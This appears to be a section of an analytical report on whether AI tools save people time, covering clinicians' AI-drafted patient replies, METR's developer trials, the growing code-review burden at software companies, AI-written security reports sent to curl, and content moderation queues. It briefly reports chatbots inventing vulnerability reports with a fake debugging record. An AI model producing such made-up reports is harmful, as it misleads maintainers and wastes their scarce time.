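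A hospital can also lose time on drafts for messages that need no answer. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, followed 75 healthcare staff in New York and found that 80% of the messages with an AI draft got no reply, which means the system produced five drafts for every reply sent. In the worked example above, where the limit was 20 seconds, a three-second glance at each of the four unneeded drafts would use up 12 of those 20 seconds.

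The same study provides the strongest evidence that drafts save time. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft, about 7% less than the 355 seconds without one. But staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, and presumably chose the ones that fitted. The comparison therefore shows how long replies take when the draft is good, and leaves out much of the time staff spent on the roughly 80% of drafts they didn't use.

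Broader reviews report similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that clinicians used few drafts, edited almost all of those they used, and saved time in some studies but not in others. Most of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed took place outside live care and typically had experts rate drafts for accuracy or empathy. These ratings help to estimate how many drafts are usable, but are little help in estimating how long a busy clinician takes to check one.

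The timed studies used models from 2023 and 2024, which are far behind today's, and newer research has mostly measured the quality of drafts. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) estimates how much editing drafts would need by comparing them with clinicians' own replies. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the best models cut the expected editing by 25% to 26%. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) leaves measuring doctors' editing time to future work. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts from two systems the hospital ran itself as better than Epic's and easier to edit, though they saw only 51 messages and the study did not measure their workload.

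Better models should produce more usable drafts that need less editing, so the older studies probably understate how much time a hospital could save now. They are better evidence that the time doctors spend reading drafts can cancel out the time they save on writing, which remains possible with any model whose drafts a doctor has to check.

### METR's trials with software developers

Researchers have run more tightly controlled trials in software, where they can randomly decide whether a developer may use AI on a given task. In an early trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers were given the same assignment. Those with AI took about 21% less time, although the uncertainty range was wide.

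METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result with developers working on their own projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 16 people who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took two hours on average. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

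Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Screen recordings show some of the reasons. The developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for output and check it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on tasks with AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI would therefore take 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. Checking took substantial time, but it probably does not explain the whole slowdown.

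The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and writing the code by hand.

The break-even condition helps explain why such experienced people lost time. They could write the code quickly themselves, so even a good suggestion saved them little. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task the developers knew best. On unfamiliar work, the tools could be very useful. One developer, using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Familiarity may also partly explain the different result at Google, where the engineers worked on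 an assignment that the researchers had set.

The trial measured only the time the developer spent on the task, including any changes made after a colleague's review. It left out the time colleagues spent checking code they had not written.

METR's follow-up suggests that newer AI tools save time. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, starting in August 2025. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI than without it (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown, but METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than these estimates.

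The main reason is that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial describes holding back important or daunting tasks too, so the original slowdown may also be somewhat too large. Time had also become harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

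METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much time either model saves over unaided work. Checking was also unusually easy because participants could run the program and time it, while a doctor has no such quick test for a reply to a patient.

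### Felt time and measured time

The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Their estimate hardly changed even after many hours of using the tools on the trial's tasks. At Stanford, clinicians were equally optimistic before and after the pilot that drafts would save them time, though the logs showed no saving.

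People now report much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suggests that people use AI for extra, less important tasks that it makes quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor purpose. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Given the progress in AI since early 2025, many respondents probably are faster, but their estimates don't reliably show how much.

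The gap may exist partly because the time saved is easier to notice than the time added. A doctor who starts from a draft can see a paragraph they did not have to type, but the extra reading takes only a few seconds per message, spread over dozens of messages. A developer may not count time spent waiting for output as work.

Another reason is that the work can become easier without taking less time. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that starting a reply may take less mental effort with a draft on the screen, though they did not measure this. One developer in METR's trial said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests that they valued something other than speed. In one hospital survey summarised by Hu and colleagues, 72% of clinicians thought that AI drafts could reduce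 their mental load, but only 41% thought that the drafts could reduce their time in the inbox.

The most striking evidence of relief comes from a five-week pilot at Stanford. Clinicians' average rating of their work burden fell from 61 before the pilot to 47 after it, on a 100-point scale. Work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a 0-to-4 scale. If the drafts caused these drops, they helped clinicians a great deal.

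There is reason to doubt that the drafts caused all of the improvement. The study had no control group, and only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, perhaps the ones who liked the tool most. Garcia and colleagues also report that clinicians used an average of only 8.6 drafts each over the whole pilot, fewer than two a week. Some clinicians may have taken ideas from a draft and then typed their own reply, which the logs would not count as use. Even so, such a large improvement from so little use suggests that other things contributed, such as a lighter period at work or clinicians' hope that the tool would help.

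Lower mental effort, if it is real, is a benefit in itself. Answering messages is a major source of burnout among doctors, so a hospital could reasonably pay for a tool that makes the inbox less tiring even if it saves no time. But it would be a mistake to then give each doctor more messages, because the doctors would work longer and could lose the relief as well.

It also matters which effort the tool removes. Writing a polite opening sentence is tiring and contributes little to the patient's safety, so a doctor loses nothing by leaving it to the software. Working out whether the advice is right for this patient is tiring too, but it is the reason for having a doctor check the draft. One of METR's developers said that with AI he "didn't really think about some of the problems". That may be harmless when automated tests and a colleague will check the code, but a reply to a patient usually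 goes out as soon as the doctor approves it. Counting the errors in sent replies would help show which kind of effort clinicians are saving, but the studies in San Diego, Stanford and Groningen did not do this.

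## Reviewing code written with AI

METR's trials timed the developers who wrote the code, but on most software teams a second person must approve a change before it takes effect. AI has added to the reviewer's work, even at companies where the developers writing the code have clearly become faster.

### From pull request to merge

A developer who wants to change a shared program edits a copy of it and opens a pull request, which shows the changed lines and explains their purpose. The developer or software chooses one or more reviewers, who read the changes and comment on particular lines. The developer then replies or revises the code. This can repeat several times before a reviewer approves the change and someone merges it into the shared code. Automated tests usually run on the new version, so the reviewer can see whether it still passes them.

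Tests can show whether code runs. Code review catches some mistakes, and it also lets colleagues learn what is changing in the program and share responsibility for it.

AI adds to the reviewer's work in four ways. Authors submit more changes, and the changes are larger. Some authors cannot explain their changes because an AI agent wrote them. Some code looks right and passes the tests but contains errors that a reviewer can find only by understanding it. The first of these effects increases the number of reviews and the other three increase the time each one takes, so the effects multiply.

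### More changes, and larger ones

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that significant lines per diff landed by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. Diffs per developer rose by 51%, and the company attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. Together, these figures imply about 3.1 times as many lines per developer (2.06 × 1.51). A developer who used to spend four hours a week reading colleagues' code would need more than twelve hours to read all of it at the same pace.

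This calculation is rough because the two figures may not cover exactly the same diffs, and because a reviewer can check a thousand lines of mechanical renaming faster than fifty lines of new logic. But reviewers were evidently falling behind. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was dropping, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Meta responded by building a system that automatically approves and merges low-risk changes.

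*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed record of a mid-sized software company, covering 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and the company reached that target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

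The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Allowing for that, the number that people looked at still rose by perhaps 60% per reviewer, which is a large increase, especially as the pull requests were also longer.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so authors probably weren't redoing more of the work. The 20% includes waiting time, so it doesn't measure how much more time reviewers spent. Other firms may see a smaller rise in volume, because this company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

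In a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%. Bhati (2026), who cites the study in *Beyond Code Generation*, explains the gap by arguing that review, testing and integration have become the bottleneck. That is plausible, although a project may also have little reason to release more often just because its developers save more changes.

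Companies that sell review tools report the same pressure, but they benefit when people think review is in crisis. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 people, 45% of whom called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The results agree with the records from Meta and the mid-sized company, which are much better evidence.

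### Authors who cannot explain their code

Newman, Bird and colleagues studied reviewers at Microsoft for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 people.

One interviewee described asking authors why they had written something a certain way and hearing, in effect, "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another tried to correct an author's AI agent through review comments while the author only passed messages along, and the agent never got it right. In both cases the reviewer had to do thinking that the author would once have done before submitting the code.

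This also slows down the review of changes that have nothing wrong with them. Reviewers used to read a careful colleague's code more quickly because they knew the colleague had already thought it through. They can't do that if the colleague may not have read the code. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's work.

Curl has had similar trouble. Stenberg's weekly report, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described a steep rise in pull requests made partly with AI, some with long AI-written explanations. Stenberg suspects that some contributors paste these in because they do not understand the change themselves. The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

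### Errors that pass the tests

An interviewee at Microsoft described an error that is hard to catch in review. An AI tool had fixed a fault in email software, but the fix would have broken the way people view their mail "99% of the time". The team noticed the problem only after merging the fix.

Tests catch only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for. An AI agent can run them repeatedly and revise its code until they pass, which removes many errors before a person sees the code. The remaining errors are ones the tests do not cover, so a reviewer has to know how the rest of the system works to spot them. This resembles Bainbridge's argument that automation takes over the easy parts of a task and leaves the hard parts to people.

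### The Microsoft survey

Newman and colleagues ran their survey in July and August 2026. They emailed 28,130 people who had recently commented on a pull request, and about 9% responded. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Among those asked about the previous six weeks, 62% agreed that keeping up with the volume and pace of review had been difficult, and 18% disagreed.

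The survey also asked people who had worked as developers before AI to compare the two periods. Most of these questions went to only some of them, to keep the survey short. The question about keeping up has 825 answers, and the others in the table have between 282 and 317. Respondents not counted in the percentages saw no change.

| Compared with before authors used AI | More often or harder | Less often or easier | Overall |
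|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with review | 56% | 22% | Worse |
| Changes that were too large | 60% | 13% | Worse |
| Authors who could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% | Worse |
| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wished | 47% | 19% | Worse |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% | Worse |
| Code that looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% | Worse |
| Problems the author should have caught | 35% | 28% | No clear change |
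| Too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% | No clear change |
| Code that ignored the project's conventions | 33% | 34% | No clear change |
| The same mistakes across many pull requests | 24% | 32% | Better |
| Descriptions without the needed context | 20% | 47% | Better |

All four ways in which AI adds to review appear here, but pull requests have not become worse in every respect. Respondents saw no clear difference in how often pull requests lacked evidence of testing, and they less often found that authors had failed to address their comments. Descriptions improved more than anything else on the list, presumably because AI tools write them. But 42% of respondents said they more often had to spend extra time working out how a change worked because the author had not explained it adequately, while 25% said they did so less often. A fluent, seemingly complete description may still not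 explain why the author chose that approach.

Among respondents, 56% also felt more mentally drained by review than before, while 24% disagreed. Most (71%) said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions, such as whether the design makes sense. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI had already cleared up many of the small mistakes. Others had made the shift because they no longer had time to read line by line. One interviewee complained that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

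People frustrated with review may have been more likely to respond to the survey, and respondents had to remember what their work was like before AI. "More often" could mean slightly more or far more. The survey is good evidence that many reviewers find the work harder, but it does not measure how many hours AI has added.

Interviewees said that repeated mistakes and ignored comments had become more common, while survey respondents said the opposite. Newman and colleagues suggest that this is because the interviewees review more than most developers and many of them work with old code that AI tools handle badly. If so, the survey averages understate the burden on the people who do the most reviewing.

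### Does AI review help reviewers keep up?

Some 82% of the respondents had also used AI to review. Of those asked, 68% said it made them faster and 11% said it made them slower. In addition, 78% thought it improved the quality of their reviews. One might therefore expect people who used AI to find it easier to keep up.

Newman and colleagues looked at whether and how often people used AI to review, and whether and how often they saw AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed. None of these was associated with less difficulty. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than people who had not, with a correlation of 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

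A link between reviewing code with AI and having trouble keeping up does not show that AI makes review harder, because reviewers with the most to read have the most reason to try a tool. Suppose one developer has 30 pull requests to review each week and another has 15, and each pull request takes 20 minutes without AI. If the busier developer uses AI and cuts the time to 14 minutes, they spend seven hours a week on review instead of ten. The other developer, without AI, spends five, so in a survey the AI user would still report more trouble keeping up.

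The interviews support this explanation. One developer built a review agent after realising that reviews could otherwise fill eight hours a day. To measure the effect of the tool itself, a company would have to give it to randomly chosen reviewers and compare their hours with those of the others. It would also have to record those hours rather than rely on reviewers' estimates, since the developers in METR's study believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

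The result counts against the idea that AI review alone can solve the problem. By mid-2026, almost everyone surveyed had some experience with AI review, but more than half found it harder to keep up than before.

One reason may be that people also have to check the AI's comments. Of those who answered a question about how they respond to such comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. More than half said that, at least half the time, AI comments missed important issues or were too long or complex. And 46% worried at least half the time that they had not looked closely enough themselves after relying on AI.

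The most popular remedies return work to the code's author. Respondents wanted authors to review their own changes, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to do so, and to say more about what a change was meant to achieve. Newman and colleagues did not test whether these remedies save reviewers time.

### Open-source projects after Copilot

Xu and colleagues studied Microsoft's open-source projects using counts of what people did, so their results don't depend on people's memory. They used *difference-in-differences*, measuring how activity in the languages that Copilot supported, such as Python, changed from the year before the preview to the year after. They then subtracted the change in unsupported languages over the same period.

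The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the pandemic, but not something that affected only one group, such as a surge of interest in Python. The researchers also could not see who used Copilot, only who worked in a language it supported.

A comparison of 2,755 projects suggests that those in supported languages had 17.7% more added lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. For a given number of pull requests, developers also made 2.4% more follow-up changes after submitting them. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the first versions needed more work. The effect is small and would also appear if reviewers had become stricter.

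The study then divides 1,699 individual contributors by how active they were before Copilot. The most active quarter are the core developers, who do most of the reviewing. The paper states that their commits fell by 42.9% compared with everyone else's, which is a mistake. The analysis used logarithms and produced a coefficient of −0.357, and to turn a coefficient *b* into a percentage change one calculates e^b − 1:

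**e^(−0.357) − 1 = 0.70 − 1 = −30%**

The 42.9% comes from dropping the minus sign, since e^0.357 − 1 = 0.429. The correct figure is therefore a fall of about 30%.

The correction also makes the paper consistent with itself, because elsewhere it gives the fall as 19%, which is the change in core developers' own commits. The coefficient for the other contributors was +0.142, a rise of about 15%. For core developers it was 0.142 − 0.357 = −0.215, a fall of about 19%. Core developers' commits were therefore at 81% of their expected level and the other contributors' at 115%, which put core developers about 30% lower relative to the others.

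The evidence that core developers reviewed more is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The estimated increase was 6.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 14%. There is better evidence that they reviewed in more projects, with an estimated increase of 5.4% and an interval of roughly 2% to 9%.

The extra reviews also seem too few to explain the drop in commits. Core developers had averaged 166 reviews a year, so a 6.5% increase is about eleven more. Xu and colleagues estimate that each core developer made 164 fewer commits a year. To account for that drop, each extra review would have to take as long as about 15 commits.

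Part of the drop may be *regression to the mean*. People selected because they were unusually active in one year will on average be less active the next, while the least active people will tend to become more active. The results follow this pattern closely, as commits rose by 43.5% in the least active quarter of developers and 12% in the next, but fell by 4% and 19% in the two most active quarters. Comparing core developers with equally active developers in the unsupported languages would deal with this problem, but the published equations appear to compare them with everyone in those languages.

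The study is therefore some evidence that AI shifts work from occasional contributors to the experts who review their code, but it probably overstates the size of the shift. The records from Meta and the mid-sized company are stronger evidence that reviewers' workload has grown, and they involve much more capable AI.

### AI-written bug reports

Maintainers of open-source software also have to check reports of security flaws, which anyone can send. For years, the curl project paid people who found real ones. In September 2025 it was receiving three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Its security team then had seven members, and more than one of them usually helped assess each report.

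In his slides, Stenberg examines one of the reports that chatbots had made up. It blamed a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen and included a fake record of a debugging session. Curl stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026, after a flood of such reports. AI models were improving at the same time, so it is hard to know how much ending the payments contributed to the decline in invented reports.

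Accurate reports then took their place. Over one weekend in October 2026 and the days that followed, about ten new reports arrived each day, and Stenberg spent most of the week sorting, answering and fixing them. That pace, equivalent to around 70 reports a week, was some 20 times the rate of September 2025. The week was exceptionally bad, but the team had also shrunk. *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026) lists six members, all in unpaid roles.

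Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the reports curl receives that were made with AI are now "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". He rejects the advice, which curl's maintainers often hear, to ignore anything made with AI, because ignoring a real vulnerability would leave curl's users exposed. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl, so they have paying customers who expect secure releases.

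A project can save a lot of time by filtering out invented reports, but filtering saves much less when most reports describe real flaws. A maintainer can close a report as soon as they find that the function it names does not exist. If the flaw is real, the project has to work out whether an attacker could use it, agree on how serious it is and write a fix. Several people may also run similar tools on the same code and report the same flaw, and a maintainer has to read each report closely enough to recognise duplicates.

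Most of this work concerns minor problems. Stenberg writes that in recent years curl could quickly judge more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity. Anthropic's scan in November produced 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the scanner's own analysis rated 44 low and one medium. Stenberg thinks other people would probably have found and reported the same flaws separately if curl had not asked for the scan. If so, receiving them together may have spared the team some duplicates, even though it meant days of work at once.

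These reports differ from sepsis alerts because new patients will always develop sepsis, whereas a flaw needs to be found only once if maintainers fix it. The number of reports could therefore fall as AI tools find the remaining flaws in old code, provided that new code does not add flaws as quickly. In October, Stenberg did not expect the number to fall for at least several months.

In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl tells people who send reports to explain the problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. This asks reporters to do more of the work and should leave maintainers with less to read, but maintainers still have to establish whether the flaw is real and how much it matters.

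### Should people still read all the code?

One response to the growing queue is to stop requiring a person to review every change, as *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) recommends. The paper argues that AI agents can now find defects, enforce a project's style and explain changes to the team faster and more cheaply than people can. In its view, the worst arrangement is to have AI write the code and require people to review it, because the queue grows with the AI's output until reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests, and the company pays for a check that gives it little protection.

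Monperrus would have a separate agent review each routine change. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility. Some companies go further. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and from Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, that require human review of every pull request, both for security and so that a person is responsible. Human review is still normal. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code.

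*The End of Code Review* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its best argument may be that human review was never very good at finding serious bugs. Monperrus cites Microsoft research from long before AI agents, which found that reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and what the author intended. This weakens the case for human review as a safety check, but not as a way for people to keep track of their software. One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues did not want to fully automate reviewing because it was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product. An agent can summarize what is happening, but a person who only reads summaries may know too little to step in when something goes wrong.

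The paper's evidence that agents can replace reviewers is less convincing. It relies heavily on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The best agents solve more than 80% of them, but the benchmark counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. A high score therefore isn't evidence that an agent would catch the errors that tests miss, which are the ones a reviewer is most needed for. However, AI has improved a lot since the studies of AI reviewers that Monperrus cites, and today's agents are probably better at reviewing than those studies suggest.

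A more serious objection is that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. Monperrus acknowledges this and proposes using several agents, built on different models, that must all agree. How well this works depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same faults. A company could test its agents by planting known faults in its code and counting how many they all miss.

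Bhati also asks what independent evidence is left when one model writes a change and another approves it. But Bhati rejects requiring people to read every line, because that would limit AI's output to what people can review. Bhati instead proposes matching the checks to the risk, with little scrutiny for a documentation change and several separate kinds of check for a change that could do serious harm.

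This is close to what Monperrus proposes, so much of the practical disagreement is about which changes count as routine. That can be hard to tell in advance. The change that would have broken email at Microsoft was a bug fix, a category Monperrus would mostly leave to agents. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers at their company do not consistently know which changes need a closer look.

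It is also unclear who is responsible for code that nobody has read. In the same survey, 48% of respondents said that when one AI agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, the person who requested the change is responsible, while 14% chose the person who approved it. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* reports that people interviewed at a large Danish company were anxious about being accountable for AI-written work that they had to make an effort to understand. Requiring a person to sign off on every change identifies someone to blame for a fault, but does little to help that person find the fault first if they have no time to read the code.

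## Content moderation and other screening queues

Online platforms let software act on posts that nobody has read. People still check some of its decisions, handle complaints about others and label the examples it learns from, so the software now creates part of a moderator's work.

### The path of a post

In a typical system, software scores each new post for how likely it is to break the platform's rules. It automatically removes posts with very high scores and sends less certain cases to a queue, where a human moderator decides. Everything else stays up unless a user reports it. Users can appeal removals, and the platform uses its moderators' decisions to train the next version of the software.

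| Step | Human work that automation removes | Human work that it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | Looking at every post | Updating the system as rules and slang change |
| Automatic removal | Reviewing obvious violations, such as copies of known videos | Finding and restoring harmless posts |
| Human queue | Searching for harmful posts | Dismissing false alarms and correcting labels |
| Appeal | None | Reviewing removals that a person might not have made |
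| Training | Some future reviews | Labelling examples in detail |

False alarms take up a lot of time in content moderation, as they do in hospitals. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), its reviewers normally find no violation in millions of machine-flagged videos every quarter. Some of that time is useful, because the reviewers' decisions also make the software more accurate.

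When software removes a post without review, the platform saves a first review but may have to handle an appeal later. Suppose a first review takes *v* seconds, an appeal takes *a* seconds, and people appeal a share *r* of automatic removals. Skipping the first review then saves staff time if:

**ra < v**

If a first review takes 20 seconds and an appeal takes five minutes, automatic removal saves the platform's staff time as long as people appeal fewer than 6.7% of removals. This calculation leaves out the time people spend appealing and the harm done when a harmless post is removed and nobody appeals.

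### Correcting the tool's labels

Moderators often say that AI tools add to their work. In *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), a Bloomberg report in The Star, 12 of the 13 moderators interviewed said that the AI tools they had to use made their jobs harder.

One of them, who uses the pseudonym Kevin, screens TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa and estimates that the AI is wrong up to 70% of the time. In one video, it flagged a car's low fuel gauge when the problem was the speedometer, which showed 200 kilometres per hour. It has also labelled a young child as 17. Kevin corrects these mistakes and adds very specific labels of his own, which takes time away from more urgent videos.

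Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation firm in Kazakhstan, estimated that about 80% of suggestions don't match and said that moderators there no longer look at them. Ignored suggestions take little of the moderators' time, even if they are usually wrong. Kevin's tool has a slightly lower estimated error rate, but it takes more of his time because he has to correct it.

These are individual testimonies, and nobody measured the error rates. The moderators also have reason to dislike the tools, since many expect to lose their jobs to AI. But their estimates could be accurate for the posts they see even if the software is very accurate overall. Suppose the software handles 960 of 1,000 posts on its own and gets ten wrong, then sends the 40 hardest to a moderator with suggested labels, 28 of which are wrong. The moderator sees an error rate of 70%, while the platform can truthfully report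 that the software was right about 96% of posts.

The companies' replies therefore don't contradict the complaints. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, said it uses AI only where it performs "significantly higher in both precision and recall than humans at scale". Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall for sensitivity. TikTok said it was at a very early stage of using AI to support moderation and that new tools had to meet quality benchmarks first. AI has improved considerably since these interviews, so today's moderators may have fewer labels to correct.

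Some of the labelling is meant to improve the software. For a video of a fight, Kevin had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hand came down at a particular speed and whether there was blood. He and his colleagues often had to review the same video, which he takes as a sign that the company was training its AI on their answers. If he is right, the platform is adding to moderators' work now in the hope of reducing it later, but those moderators may not be there to benefit.

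Even small corrections matter when moderators have little time for each post. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes doctoral student Tania Chatterjee's interviews with moderators in India, who typically had to assess about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds without a break. If a moderator at that pace had to correct one label in ten and needed 20 extra seconds each time, the corrections would take 50 minutes of the shift.

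Chatterjee found that moderators often chose whatever took the least time. They did the quick items first and left the complicated ones, and they relied on automated tools to remove flagged words because that was faster than assessing them themselves. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps while making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. This kind of shortcut saves a few seconds in the queue but can lead to an appeal that takes minutes.

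### Volunteer moderators on Reddit

Reddit leaves much of its moderation to volunteers, who each look after one or more communities. They can set up AutoModerator, a tool that hides or flags posts that match rules they have written. Those posts go into a queue, along with posts that users have reported or Reddit's spam filters have caught.

In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators and found that they used the queue most of all to check what the filters had removed. Some pointed out that these posts appear nowhere else, so a harmless one stays hidden until a moderator finds it. The filter saves moderators from searching the whole community for bad posts, but they then have to check the removed posts for mistakes.

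Review can be quick. One moderator said the queue usually held fewer than 150 items and took less than ten minutes to clear, or about four seconds per item. Other items take much longer because a comment that looks like abuse may be a joke between friends. Over 84% of the moderators at least sometimes left the queue to find more context, such as the rest of the conversation or the person's earlier posts.

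Moderators also duplicate one another's work. Almost three quarters (74.5%) had dealt with a report at the same time as a colleague. Most said this was rare or occasional, but it happened often in some large communities. One moderator whose team nearly always had a backlog complained that "we're wasting time".

The survey did not compare communities with and without filters, so it can't show whether filters add to moderators' total hours. Some moderators find filters helpful. One who runs two communities with millions of members leaves most of the work to AutoModerator and custom AI tools, and thinks moderators should spend their time on community building instead. Another told MIT Technology Review that AutoModerator had made the work easier by checking titles and spotting patterns typical of spam.

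A better filter could still increase moderators' work by finding posts they now miss. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) cites an estimate that Reddit's volunteer moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in total in 2020, and a study that found moderators removed only about one in ten antisocial comments. Some of the rest may have broken no rule, but a filter that flagged them all would give moderators far more to read, even if every comment it flagged was antisocial.

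### Appeals and reversals

When the pandemic forced YouTube to send many reviewers home in 2020, it let software remove more videos without review rather than remove only what the remaining staff could check. YouTube knew this would take down some harmless videos, and it assigned extra staff to appeals.

The numbers of videos removed before and after the change come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeal figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the reinstatement figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

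| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals almost doubled, mainly because removals did. People appealed nearly the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. Reinstatements rose by 120,000 while appeals rose by 159,000, which suggests that most of the extra appeals were justified.

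YouTube almost certainly still saved staff time. With 2.9 appeals per 100 removals, an appeal would have to take about 35 times as long as a first review to cancel the saving. However, YouTube probably kept appeals down in 2020 by mostly not giving strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, which gave creators less reason to appeal. A strike normally stops a creator from posting for a week, and three strikes within 90 days end the channel. Many creators may also not have cared much about the removed video, since 42% of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

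People who think a removal was wrong are more likely to appeal, but some don't, so the low appeal rate doesn't mean that 97% of the removals were correct. When people don't appeal, their videos stay down and add nothing to the platform's workload. By September, YouTube was bringing human reviewers back.

Extra appeals are hard on moderators whose quotas stay the same. Michael Nkoko, who used to moderate for a Meta contractor, told Bloomberg that some of the AI's removals "just didn't make sense" and that the appeals created more work on top of a daily quota. Meta replied that only a small portion of its removals are mistakes. Even a small share of a very large number of removals can fill a moderator's day. In January 2025, Meta had written that its automated scanning produced too many mistakes, and it decided to focus those systems on serious violations.

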